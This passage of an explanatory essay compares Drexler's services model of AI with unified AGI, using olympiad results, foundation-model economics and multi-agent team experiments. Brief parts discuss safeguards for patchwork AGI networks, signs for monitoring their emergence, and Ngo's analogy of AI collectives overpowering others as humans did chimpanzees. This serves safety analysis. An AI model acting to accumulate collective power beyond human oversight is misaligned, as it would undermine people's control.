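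Developers could also pool the work without building one integrated system, by building the reasoning part once as a service that the other three use. This would also take 16 units, plus the overhead of communication between them. Drexler expected that if a system was trained with access to an efficient outside resource and under pressure to save computation, it wouldn't develop the same ability itself.

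He thought that a shared service might even be better than an ability learned inside one product. Children chasing balls rarely appear in recordings of roads but are common on playgrounds. A car trained only on roads may not predict them well, whereas a service that predicts human behaviour for many customers could learn from playgrounds too. The inequality above compares systems that learn from the same situations, so it does not account for knowledge that a separately trained component can bring from elsewhere. An integrated system could also train on playgrounds, but only if its developers thought to include them.

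In his emails to Shah, Drexler added that direct links between distant competences are probably sparse. He gave the examples of organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics, image interpretation, algorithm design and traffic planning, and expected few pairs of these to have much to contribute to each other. He thought this came from the tasks themselves, not from the limits of human minds. Shah suspected that human limits were the cause, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this. Very few people know both particle physics and ancient Greek well enough to notice a connection, which is one reason to take his suspicion seriously.

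Another commenter suggested, as an experiment, connecting the internal layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then continuing to train them. If the processing in one is useful to the other, training should strengthen the connections between them.

Weak connections would support Drexler's claim about distant competences, but they wouldn't refute Ngo. Greek and particle physics may contribute nothing to each other and still both depend on memory, inference and the ability to notice a mistake. The whole is better described as one general system with seven specialities if its performance comes mostly from these shared abilities, and as seven services that share a tool if it comes mostly from abilities specific to each field.

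### Learning a new job quickly

People can take up a new job without repeating their whole education. Ngo argued that an AI system would be more efficient if it could do the same, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service. In his view, metalearning (learning how to learn) is very important and doesn't fit naturally into CAIS.

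In a series of essays on AGI safety in 2020, Ngo distinguished two approaches to AI. A task-based system trains on each task it will perform. A generalisation-based system trains broadly and can perform new tasks with little or no training on them, as language models had begun to do. The task-based approach can achieve a lot where data is plentiful, but Ngo gave chief executive as an example of a job with too little data for it.

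Suppose 500 large companies each made four major strategic decisions a year, and somebody kept complete records for 50 years. That would produce only 100,000 examples, compared with the tens of millions of sentence pairs that Google used for translation. A system would also learn less from each example, because the results of a merger take years to appear and depend partly on luck, and nobody finds out what would have happened without it. Many of the older decisions would concern products and markets that no longer exist. Human executives cope with such limited evidence partly by drawing on experience unrelated to running a company.

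Services could do parts of the job. Much more data is available for forecasting sales, reviewing contracts and estimating the cost of a factory. But someone would still have to decide what to do when the forecasts look good, the contract is risky and a competitor has just cut its prices. A person could keep that role, at least while people make better decisions than the available services.

Drexler's collection already includes metalearning services. He also considered that open-ended learning might produce an opaque, unitary system. He thought developers could use that system's abilities to build more compact systems, since extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience. The general learner would then stay in development, and customers would use its more limited products.

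Extracting specialised products from a general learner would work well for skills that developers can identify in advance. It would work less well for an executive, who doesn't know what next year's problems will be. If a new problem needed an answer the same day, the company would rather have the general learner than a product extracted from it a year earlier. Drexler could call the learner a service if it worked on one request at a time, but such a service would be close to a unified AGI in Ngo's sense.

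### End-to-end training on one task and on many

Shah relied heavily on the record of end-to-end training. By 2019, integrated systems had overtaken structured ones in computer vision and natural language processing, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He concluded that an integrated system with enough data, computing power and model size would outperform a modular collection of services on any particular task.

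Drexler replied by email that success on single tasks doesn't carry over to a broad set of them. A translator has one kind of input, one kind of output and one measure of success, while a system that converses, drives vehicles and does AI research has many of each. Drexler asked what inputs, internal design, outputs and objectives would let one undifferentiated system learn all these tasks efficiently and well. Researchers at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He expected broad systems to contain many end-to-end processes, each trained for its own purpose.

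Drexler and Shah could both be right, because Shah's claim was about one task at a time. If an integrated translator beats every modular translator, and an integrated driver beats every modular driver, the result is two integrated systems that are both still services. Merging the translator with the driver needs a further argument, and Ngo's arguments about shared faculties and fast learning are the best candidates. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in particular bounded tasks.

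Drexler also warned against predicting the structure of AI products from that of research systems. Good research explores new and preferably simple methods, such as training a neural network end to end with little added structure to find out what it can do, whereas good engineering uses reliable components and accepts as much complexity as the job requires. He therefore expected practical systems to increasingly combine neural networks with conventional software as the technology matured. This explains why impressive research systems might be more integrated than the products that follow them, but not why engineers would keep the extra components if the simpler method came to perform better.

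A commenter on Shah's summary pointed out that services can also train together. For example, a language service might support several text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrection and a translator. Each would send its errors back to the language service, which would adjust its representation of language to suit all of them. Where ordinary error signals can't pass between services, developers might treat the network as a stochastic computation graph, a diagram of connected calculations, some of which involve chance. There are methods for estimating how to adjust each part of such a graph.

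Developers could train one group of services together and leave the rest separate, so a system could fall anywhere between a modular collection and a single end-to-end system. Shah broadly agreed, and expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to one another. The services would also become harder to replace, because a new language service might not work with a translator that had adapted to the old one.

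### A moving frontier

Two years after his original summary, Shah restated his view. He argued that structured systems do better when data, computing power and model size are limited, so they are the first to perform a difficult task. As all three grow, an integrated system overtakes them on that task. By then, people have found still harder tasks that only structured systems can do. The harder the task, the more resources an integrated system needs to take the lead. Shah expected this pattern to continue until slightly past human-level AI and made no prediction beyond that.

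Some invented numbers make the pattern easier to see. Let L be the base-10 logarithm of the resources available, with data, computing power and model size combined into one quantity. L = 3 then means 1,000 units of resources, and L = 4 means 10,000. On an easier task, a structured system scores 70 + 5L and an integrated one scores 40 + 15L. The structured system starts 30 points ahead, but the integrated one gains 10 more points for every tenfold increase in resources. They are equal when

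70 + 5L = 40 + 15L

which gives L = 3 and a score of 85. On a harder task, the structured system scores 60 + 5L and the integrated one scores 15 + 15L. The structured system now starts 45 points ahead, so they are equal at L = 4.5, with a score of 82.5.

| L | Easier task, structured | Easier task, integrated | Harder task, structured | Harder task, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
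| 3 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 92.5 | 107.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 115 | 85 | 90 |

At L = 4, a customer would get the best results by using the integrated system for the easier task and the structured system for the harder one. The second crossing takes about 32 (10^1.5) times as many resources as the first. In general, if the structured system scores a + bL and the integrated one c + dL, they cross at L = (a − c)/(d − b), where a − c is the head start that structure provides and d − b is how much faster the integrated system improves.

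### What would prevent a crossing

The model assumes that both lines stay straight. If the integrated system stopped improving at 80 on the easier task, it would never reach the crossing at 85. The model also assumes that resources keep growing. If they stopped at L = 4, the structured system would keep its lead on the harder task.

Combining all resources into one number can hide a shortage of one of them. Computing power might increase a thousandfold while the number of past mergers stays almost the same. An integrated system that learned only from mergers would then soon run out of useful training data, but one that generalised from other subjects could avoid the shortage. This is why Ngo's distinction between the two approaches matters here.

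Performance may also depend on how closely a situation resembles those in training. Shah limited his claim to situations like those in training, and agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar ones. Suppose that unfamiliar conditions lower the integrated system's score on the easier task by 20 points and don't affect the structured system's score. The integrated score becomes 20 + 15L, and the two scores are equal at L = 5 instead of L = 3. The integrated system would then need 100 times as many resources as before to catch up.

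The least realistic assumption may be that a structured system keeps improving slowly while integrated systems improve quickly, because developers can use integrated systems as components of structured ones. If better components raised the structured system's score to 70 + 15L, an integrated system at 40 + 15L would stay 30 points behind at every level of resources. Ngo would expect the fixed interfaces to limit the structured system eventually. Drexler could answer that developers can train the components together, which would loosen the interfaces but also make the system less clearly structured.

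A single system could exceed humans without overtaking the structured systems. Suppose that humans score 80 on both tasks, and that one integrated system achieves both of the integrated scores in the table. Structured systems match humans on the harder task at L = 4, and the integrated system does so at about L = 4.33. By then the integrated system already beats humans on the easier task, although a structured system remains the better choice for the harder task until L = 4.5. If humans instead scored 90 on the harder task, the integrated system would reach that score first, at L = 5, while structured systems would need L = 6. The AI systems would then collectively match humans on both tasks only when the single system did, so there would be no lag between the two.

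## What general-purpose models did to task-specific AI

Shah's case for end-to-end training applied to one task at a time, because in 2019 nobody had a single network that did many unrelated tasks well. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to continue text. Its successors could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, although nobody had built them specifically for any of those tasks. Drexler had expected separate systems to do them.

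### Train once, adapt many times

Suppose a law firm wants software that finds risky clauses in contracts. A developer who builds one model per task collects contracts, asks lawyers to mark the risky clauses, and trains a new network from random parameters. The network has to learn both English and what makes a clause risky from those contracts. When a hospital then asks for software that summarises medical notes, the developer starts again without reusing anything the first network learned.

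The alternative has two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains one large network on a vast mixture of text, usually by making it predict the next word. Predicting the next word well in contracts, physics lectures and family quarrels requires some knowledge of all three. In adaptation, developers fit the network to a particular job by fine-tuning it on a modest set of examples, using reinforcement learning, or writing instructions, known as a prompt. The law firm and the hospital then start from the same network, which can already process English text.

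Let T be the cost of training one specialist from scratch, F the cost of pretraining a broad model, and A the cost of adapting it to one task, with A less than T. Covering n tasks costs nT with separate specialists and F + nA with a shared model, so the shared model is cheaper once

n > F/(T − A)

The 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives a hypothetical example in which each specialist model costs $1 trillion, while a broad model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with specialists and about $1.1 trillion with the broad model.

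In this example, a shared model changes the expected pace of automation as well as its cost. With separate specialists, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and slowly move on to less profitable ones. With a shared model, most of the spending comes before the first task, and then many tasks become affordable at about the same time. How well this describes a given field depends on T. If a specialist costs only $6 million, a broad model $500 million and an adaptation $1 million, the broad model is cheaper only if it covers more than 100 tasks.

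### What the critique and Drexler each conceded

The post criticized Drexler for neglecting such models, which it called foundation models. General intelligence could now also mean one large model's ability to apply its knowledge to almost any task. The post also predicted a more concentrated industry than a reader of Drexler would have guessed. Pretraining costs so much that only a few firms could afford it, and a firm operating at a hundredth of the leader's scale would have almost no customers.

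However, the post kept much of the services model. It excused the omission because developers had only just begun to fine-tune language models when the report appeared, and it said that the core of the services model might still be right. It also allowed for specialized models. A large general model is expensive to run, so developers would compress it after adapting it to a job like translation. They would have much less reason to compress a model that did a chief executive's work, because that job may need all of the model's abilities.

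The post credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit. One reader objected that millions of copies of a single model are not millions of AIs in any interesting sense, since they have the same memories, much the same values and no rival factions. The writer answered that copies of GPT-4 weren't coordinating to achieve anything, and that each was a bounded service like those Drexler had described. Both can be right, because the copies are one system in terms of capability but act separately.

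Drexler looked back at his report the same year and thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but now one general technology provided many distinct ones. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services, since a single network could evidently have broad abilities. General systems that act on their own might be easier to build than he had thought.

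Drexler still held that AI systems would fill focused roles. Developers continued to give general-purpose models specific jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, and he concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than AI services. He also expected other kinds of neural network to go on providing services such as protein structure prediction and robot control.

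This defence works for bounded roles, but it weakens the case for a lag between a complete set of services and a unified AGI. In 2019, a narrow job was usually done by a narrow system, so a complete set of services could exist without any broad system. If one model can fill most of the roles, the set may contain a unified AGI, or something close to one, as soon as it is complete.

### A programming contest, entered twice

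The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. OpenAI tried both a general model and a specialised system on the 2024 problems and described them in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The general model, o1, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1 and was trained further on hard programming problems.

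Engineers also designed a procedure for o1-ioi to follow. The system split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then ran the candidates on test inputs it had generated, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants had. In the live contest it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Picking the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average.

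OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure. The company sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The score was 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program before submitting it, by writing a slow but simple program that was sure to be right and comparing their answers.

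Ratings on CodeForces, a website for programming contests, separate the contributions more finely.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, discarding programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, and about three quarters of that gain came from the selection software. The next general model, o3, then beat the specialised o1 by 510 points. Ngo would have predicted this, since a strategy that emerged from training replaced one that people had designed. But o3 was also trained with much more reinforcement learning, and for the olympiad problems OpenAI used a version with more recent training data. The comparison is therefore between a newer general model and an older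 specialised one, and a specialised version of o3 might have done better still.

### Olympiad mathematics in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind made a similar change in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let software check each step of a proof. After two to three days of computation, the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

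A year later, an advanced version of the general model Gemini, in a mode called Deep Think, read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs the same way. According to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), it solved five problems within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35. Olympiad officials graded the answers but did not examine the system that produced them.

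The problems differed between the two years, so the seven-point gap is not a precise measure of improvement. The time saved and the end of expert translation are clearer gains. Neither system was purely general-purpose or purely specialised. Luong and Lockhart say that this version of Gemini had extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. On the specialised side, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) credits part of AlphaGeometry2's improvement to a language model with Gemini's architecture.

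Specialisation can also be entirely in the harness. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes software that makes a model check and revise its own proofs, and that works with different models. Using models then available to the public, it too reached gold level. Public models without this software had scored below 40 per cent on the same problems.

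### The contests of 2026

AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes a system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known abroad as RedNote. According to the Romanian newspaper report *Premieră mondială* (Jurnalul, 2026), olympiad officials also gave full marks to a system from Huawei. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

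HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that an investor, Deedy Das, said four more systems had scored 42 in his own test. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. According to Jurnalul, AI agents graded the test, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI grading can go wrong. The team entered a system that combined Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model from the chip company Nvidia, with two versions of it trained further on proofs. The system used no formal prover or other tools. AI judges gave its answers roughly 32 points, but the olympiad's graders gave them 30, one above the gold cutoff. The whole difference came from two problems, where the graders gave one point each to proofs that the AI judges had scored higher. A formal system like AlphaProof has an advantage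 here because software checks its steps.

Perfect scores also make the contest useless for ranking the systems that achieve them. If a general model and a specialist both score 42, researchers need a harder test to tell which is better.

In programming, a specialized model set the record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Ultra further on contest problems and running it during IOI 2026 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The model scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 Nvidia processors.

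### Specialists made from general models

Ficek and colleagues also tested the same models before and after specialised training, which gives a cleaner comparison than either pair above. Nano is a small model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and Ultra is a large one that uses 55 billion. "CC" marks the versions trained for competitive coding. GLM-5.2 is a general model from another developer. The scores are percentages for single attempts on three sets of contest problems.

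| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Specialised training helped both models on all three sets. It brought Nano roughly level with an unspecialised model with about 18 times as many active parameters, which is a strong commercial reason to specialise. It helped Ultra much less, perhaps because Ultra was already good, though it also received less of the training. GLM-5.2 beat both specialists on all three sets. A specialist built on a weaker model can lose to a stronger general model, much as o1-ioi lost to o3.

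The specialists learned mostly from general models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for Nano to imitate. Imitating them raised Nano's IOI score from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning, in which Nano learned from its own attempts, then added less than two points. Without the worked solutions, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score only to 24.9 per cent. Nano-CC resembles the compact products that Drexler thought developers could extract from a general learner.

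The harness mattered even more for Ultra. Specialised training raised its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 by about 31 points out of 600. The harness, which submitted batches of varied programs, read the scores and tried again, then raised the score from 304 to 502. Testing whether the 2026 record depended on a specialised model would require running GLM-5.2 in the same harness.

### Where specialists have the advantage

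Geometry is the best case for a narrow system in these contests. AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of AlphaGeometry 2, has a symbolic engine that derives everything that follows from a diagram. Many proofs need a point that isn't in the diagram, and a language model suggests where to add one. A later solver, HAGeo, replaces the language model with simple rules, such as adding midpoints, reflections and the points where lines meet circles. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts HAGeo at gold-medal level too.

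So a program limited to geometry can match excellent students at it. It also matches the general models, which win gold medals too, but does not outperform them. Formal methods also do not guarantee sound results in practice. The HAGeo paper, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), identifies a step in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs where three points are assumed, without proof, to lie on a line.

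Geometry suits a specialized system because a small language can describe most of its problems and a few rules generate most of the useful moves. But AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66 per cent of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its successor's could express 88 per cent. However good its reasoning engine was, neither system could solve the remaining geometry problems or any in algebra and combinatorics.

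Other fields should favour specialist systems more than the olympiads do. A weather model takes in a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and returns another grid. A protein model turns a sequence of amino acids into the positions of atoms. Text is an awkward format for either task, and training on novels and court rulings seems unlikely to help. In chess, a program gains from examining huge numbers of positions before its clock runs out, and a large language model is slow to examine each one.

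These are reasons to expect specialist models to last longer in such fields, and they fit Drexler's view that learning one subject helps little with a distant one. Contest results in mathematics and programming can't test this view, because both subjects depend on careful reasoning in text, where shared knowledge helps most. A proper test would compare a general model and a specialist on the same forecasts or proteins, and would include running costs.

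### When the general model calls a specialist

A general model can outperform people at a task without beating a specialised system, as long as it can use that system. Suppose that people score 80 at predicting protein structures, a general model scores 55, and a specialised predictor scores 95. If the model calls the predictor correctly nine times in ten and otherwise makes its own prediction, the two together average 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91.

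The package now exceeds humans, but the general model alone does not. People could use the predictor too, and if they always used it correctly, they would score 95 and beat the package. A claim that one system exceeds humans should therefore specify which tools the system had and whether the humans had them too.

o3 wrote the slow checking programs itself, which sets them apart from tools that someone else supplied. Each was a narrow tool that the model built and used for one problem. Drexler's development service was supposed to build tools for the whole collection of services, and here a single model did so on a small scale. A model that could build a good weather forecaster on request would have a much stronger claim to being able to forecast the weather than one that only had access to someone else's forecaster.

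### One set of weights, many services

A company can sell the same weights (the parameters of a trained network) as a translator, a contract reviewer and a tutor by giving each product its own prompt, permissions and time limit. Each product does a bounded job and stops, so it meets Drexler's definition of a service. But those settings limit the product, not the underlying model. Google's 2016 translation network couldn't review a contract, whereas the weights inside the new translator can.

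The lag therefore depends on what s stands for in the earlier definitions. If s is a product, no single s does every task, however capable the weights are, and the lag might never end. If s is a set of weights, one s may do them all, and there might be no lag. Ngo's definition concerns what a system can do, so the second reading suits it better. Fine-tuned versions are an intermediate case, because they share an ancestor but have different weights. Among Ultra-CC and the two proof-trained versions of Ultra, success by one in programming and another in mathematics doesn't establish that any one of them can do both.

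Gemini comes closer to demonstrating breadth. Two months after the 2025 mathematical olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and solved a problem that no university team solved (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). In 2024, Google DeepMind needed two specialised systems for mathematics alone. Still, it may have adapted Gemini differently for each 2025 contest, and both contests set short written problems with answers that judges can mark. Demonstrating the breadth of a unified AGI would require testing one fixed version on work that is long, poorly specified or not written down.

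## How teams of AI agents gain abilities their members lack

One general-purpose model can fill many roles, but companies can also split a job among a team of models. The team's members are usually agents, language models that keep using tools, such as a search engine, until they finish a task. If a team can do something that none of its members can do alone, AI could collectively exceed humans even if no single system does.

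A patchwork AGI is a network of agents that has general ability even though none of the agents is an AGI. A collective AGI is a group of generally intelligent AIs that work together, such as many copies of one model. Ngo described collective AGI in a 2020 essay, *AGIs as collectives*. A reader of the essay proposed testing whether a system is several AIs by cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still work towards a goal. A similar test would distinguish a patchwork from a group of copies. Half of a patchwork might be able to search the web but not read a balance sheet, whereas half of a group of copies could still do every job, only more slowly.

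### A financial report by four agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, though their main aim is to propose safeguards for networks of agents. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans can routinely do. That is a lower bar than the collective threshold, which requires AI to outperform humans, so a patchwork AGI could exist before AI crossed that threshold.

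In one example, four agents produce a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

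These agents differ more in their tools than in their intelligence. All four could run on the same model, and a developer could give one agent the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code. The example shows how a team can have an ability its members lack, but a single agent with all the tools might do just as well. Harnesses also make agents differ. A harness that leads a model through the steps of a legal review may improve its legal work but make it worse at other things.

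Agents need a way to find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, and think such standards may matter as much as the skills themselves. If 100 agents all need to work together, a shared standard lets each agent follow one set of rules instead of requiring up to 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair.

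Standards lower transaction costs, the costs of bringing another agent into a job. If handing part of a job to a specialist saves $2 but costs $5 to arrange and check, nobody will do it. If the cost falls to $1, everybody with a similar job has a reason to start at about the same time. Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of agents to stay sparse while these costs are high, and warn that the networks could grow very quickly if the costs fell close to zero. They also note that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity, because firms had to reorganise before they benefited.

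Agents may not need an orchestrator, because they could borrow skills from one another directly or buy them in a market. People could supply some skills too. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. But skills supplied by people don't count towards the collective threshold, which requires AI to do better than humans at those tasks too.

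### Signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged

A developer can test a single AGI before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date. It might form gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that divides tasks better.

The main sign Tomašev and colleagues propose is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks the best groups of agents complete, and how fast new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also look for "intelligence cores", the paper's term for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of data.

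Applying the main sign requires testing the members fairly. If an agent fails alone because it lacked a tool or ran out of time, the team's success may only reflect better tools or more time. Data traffic is easier to observe but more ambiguous, because a payment service would also be a stable, busy part of the network without making it more intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no clear moment of arrival, and suggest monitoring trends as well as thresholds.

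### Copies that work together

Ngo expected that anyone who trained an AGI would want to copy it many times to get more work out of it. Unlike Drexler's services, the copies would be very similar, and each could take on any role. A copy that spent the morning writing software could spend the afternoon reviewing contracts. The group could therefore divide a task without finding or building a specialist for each part.

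Identical copies of an AI can learn from one another only after they have done different things. If 1,000 copies each spend a week on a different experiment and share their results, every copy can start the next week with the findings of all 1,000. Ngo compares this to human culture. He argues that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans accumulated and passed on knowledge, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world. This shared knowledge made the group far more capable than any member.

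He still thought that a single AGI would probably use the same resources more efficiently, because its parts would be trained to work closely together. He expected a person with a brain twice as large to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. A group is more flexible, however, because it can reorganise how its members debate and share information, and people have found it much easier to improve their institutions than their brains.

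Training a group to cooperate is also difficult. When a team succeeds, developers may not be able to tell which member deserves the credit. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, and it then learns from the drop in reward to stop trying.

If each copy already beats humans at nearly every task, there is no longer a lag between AI collectively exceeding humans and a single system doing so. But a system can be general without being superhuman, and copies of such a system could exceed humans on a task by correcting one another's work before any single copy does so alone.

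Copies also help when only one attempt has to succeed. If each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 copies solves it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent. The team still needs somebody who can recognise the right answer, and the chance is lower if the copies tend to fail for the same reason, as copies of one model may well do.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

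*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same prompts, tools and total computation. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per attempt. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

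The researchers tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

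| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Design of best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 34.7 | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9 | 66.4 | Decentralised | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0 | Independent | +1.7% |
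| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1 | Hybrid | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 | Hybrid | −39.1% |

Across all team designs and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The worst result came from independent teams, which completed only 17 per cent of the Minecraft tasks. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because the researchers used only 20 tasks from each.

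The finance result strongly supports the example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, because the single agent had all the tools and still did much worse. In the centralised teams, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed operations, all without waiting for one another. The single agent worked through the same sources one after another and covered too little.

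The Minecraft tasks had no such parts. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

In a sequential task, each step depends on what earlier steps have done. A single agent has access to the whole history, while a team has to compress it into messages and may leave out something important. When the total number of tokens is fixed, messages also leave fewer tokens for the task. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. If each system had exactly 4,800 tokens in total, the single agent would have about 670 per turn, the centralised team 170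 and the hybrid team 110.

Teams tended to help more where single agents did badly. Kim and colleagues estimate that once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding agents usually lowers the score. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But decentralised teams still gained slightly on the office tasks, where single agents already completed 62.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues treat the statistical effect behind this estimate as unconfirmed because they had only six benchmarks. If the pattern is real, a better model will take over some tasks that now need a team, and teams will keep their advantage on harder ones. Shah describes a similar moving frontier between structured and integrated systems.

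The experiment is a better test of copies than of patchworks, because in the main comparison all the agents in a team ran on the same model and differed only in their prompted roles. In a small extra test on the web-search tasks, centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Strong workers also mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which is some evidence against the idea that a better orchestrator could suddenly turn a network of weak agents into an AGI. But none of the agents had specialist training, so a team of real specialists might do better.

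### Teams with more to spend

Comparing a team with a single agent is fairest when their budgets are equal, but one reason to build a team is that it can use a larger budget than a single agent can. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that does this. A lead agent plans the research and creates several subagents, which search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can consider at once) and sends back a summary of its findings.

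A team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

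The team also used far more computation. Anthropic says that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore combines the effects of cooperation and extra computation.

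However, a single agent may not be able to use a bigger budget. If the relevant documents contain 2 million tokens and a model can take in only 200,000, the agent must drop some of the text as it reads more. A dozen subagents could each read a share and pass on a page of notes. The team can then do something that one agent can't, even though every member is a general-purpose model. A better model can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

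Early versions of the system created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent asked only for research on a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic improved the system by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on sources and clear limits. It still considered teams a poor fit for work with many dependencies, including most programming.

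Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of AI agents could grow larger than human teams without the usual bureaucracy, because one coordinating agent could in principle talk directly to every member. Kim and colleagues found that coordination became more expensive as teams grew. Their estimate of the total number of turns T for a team of n agents is

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

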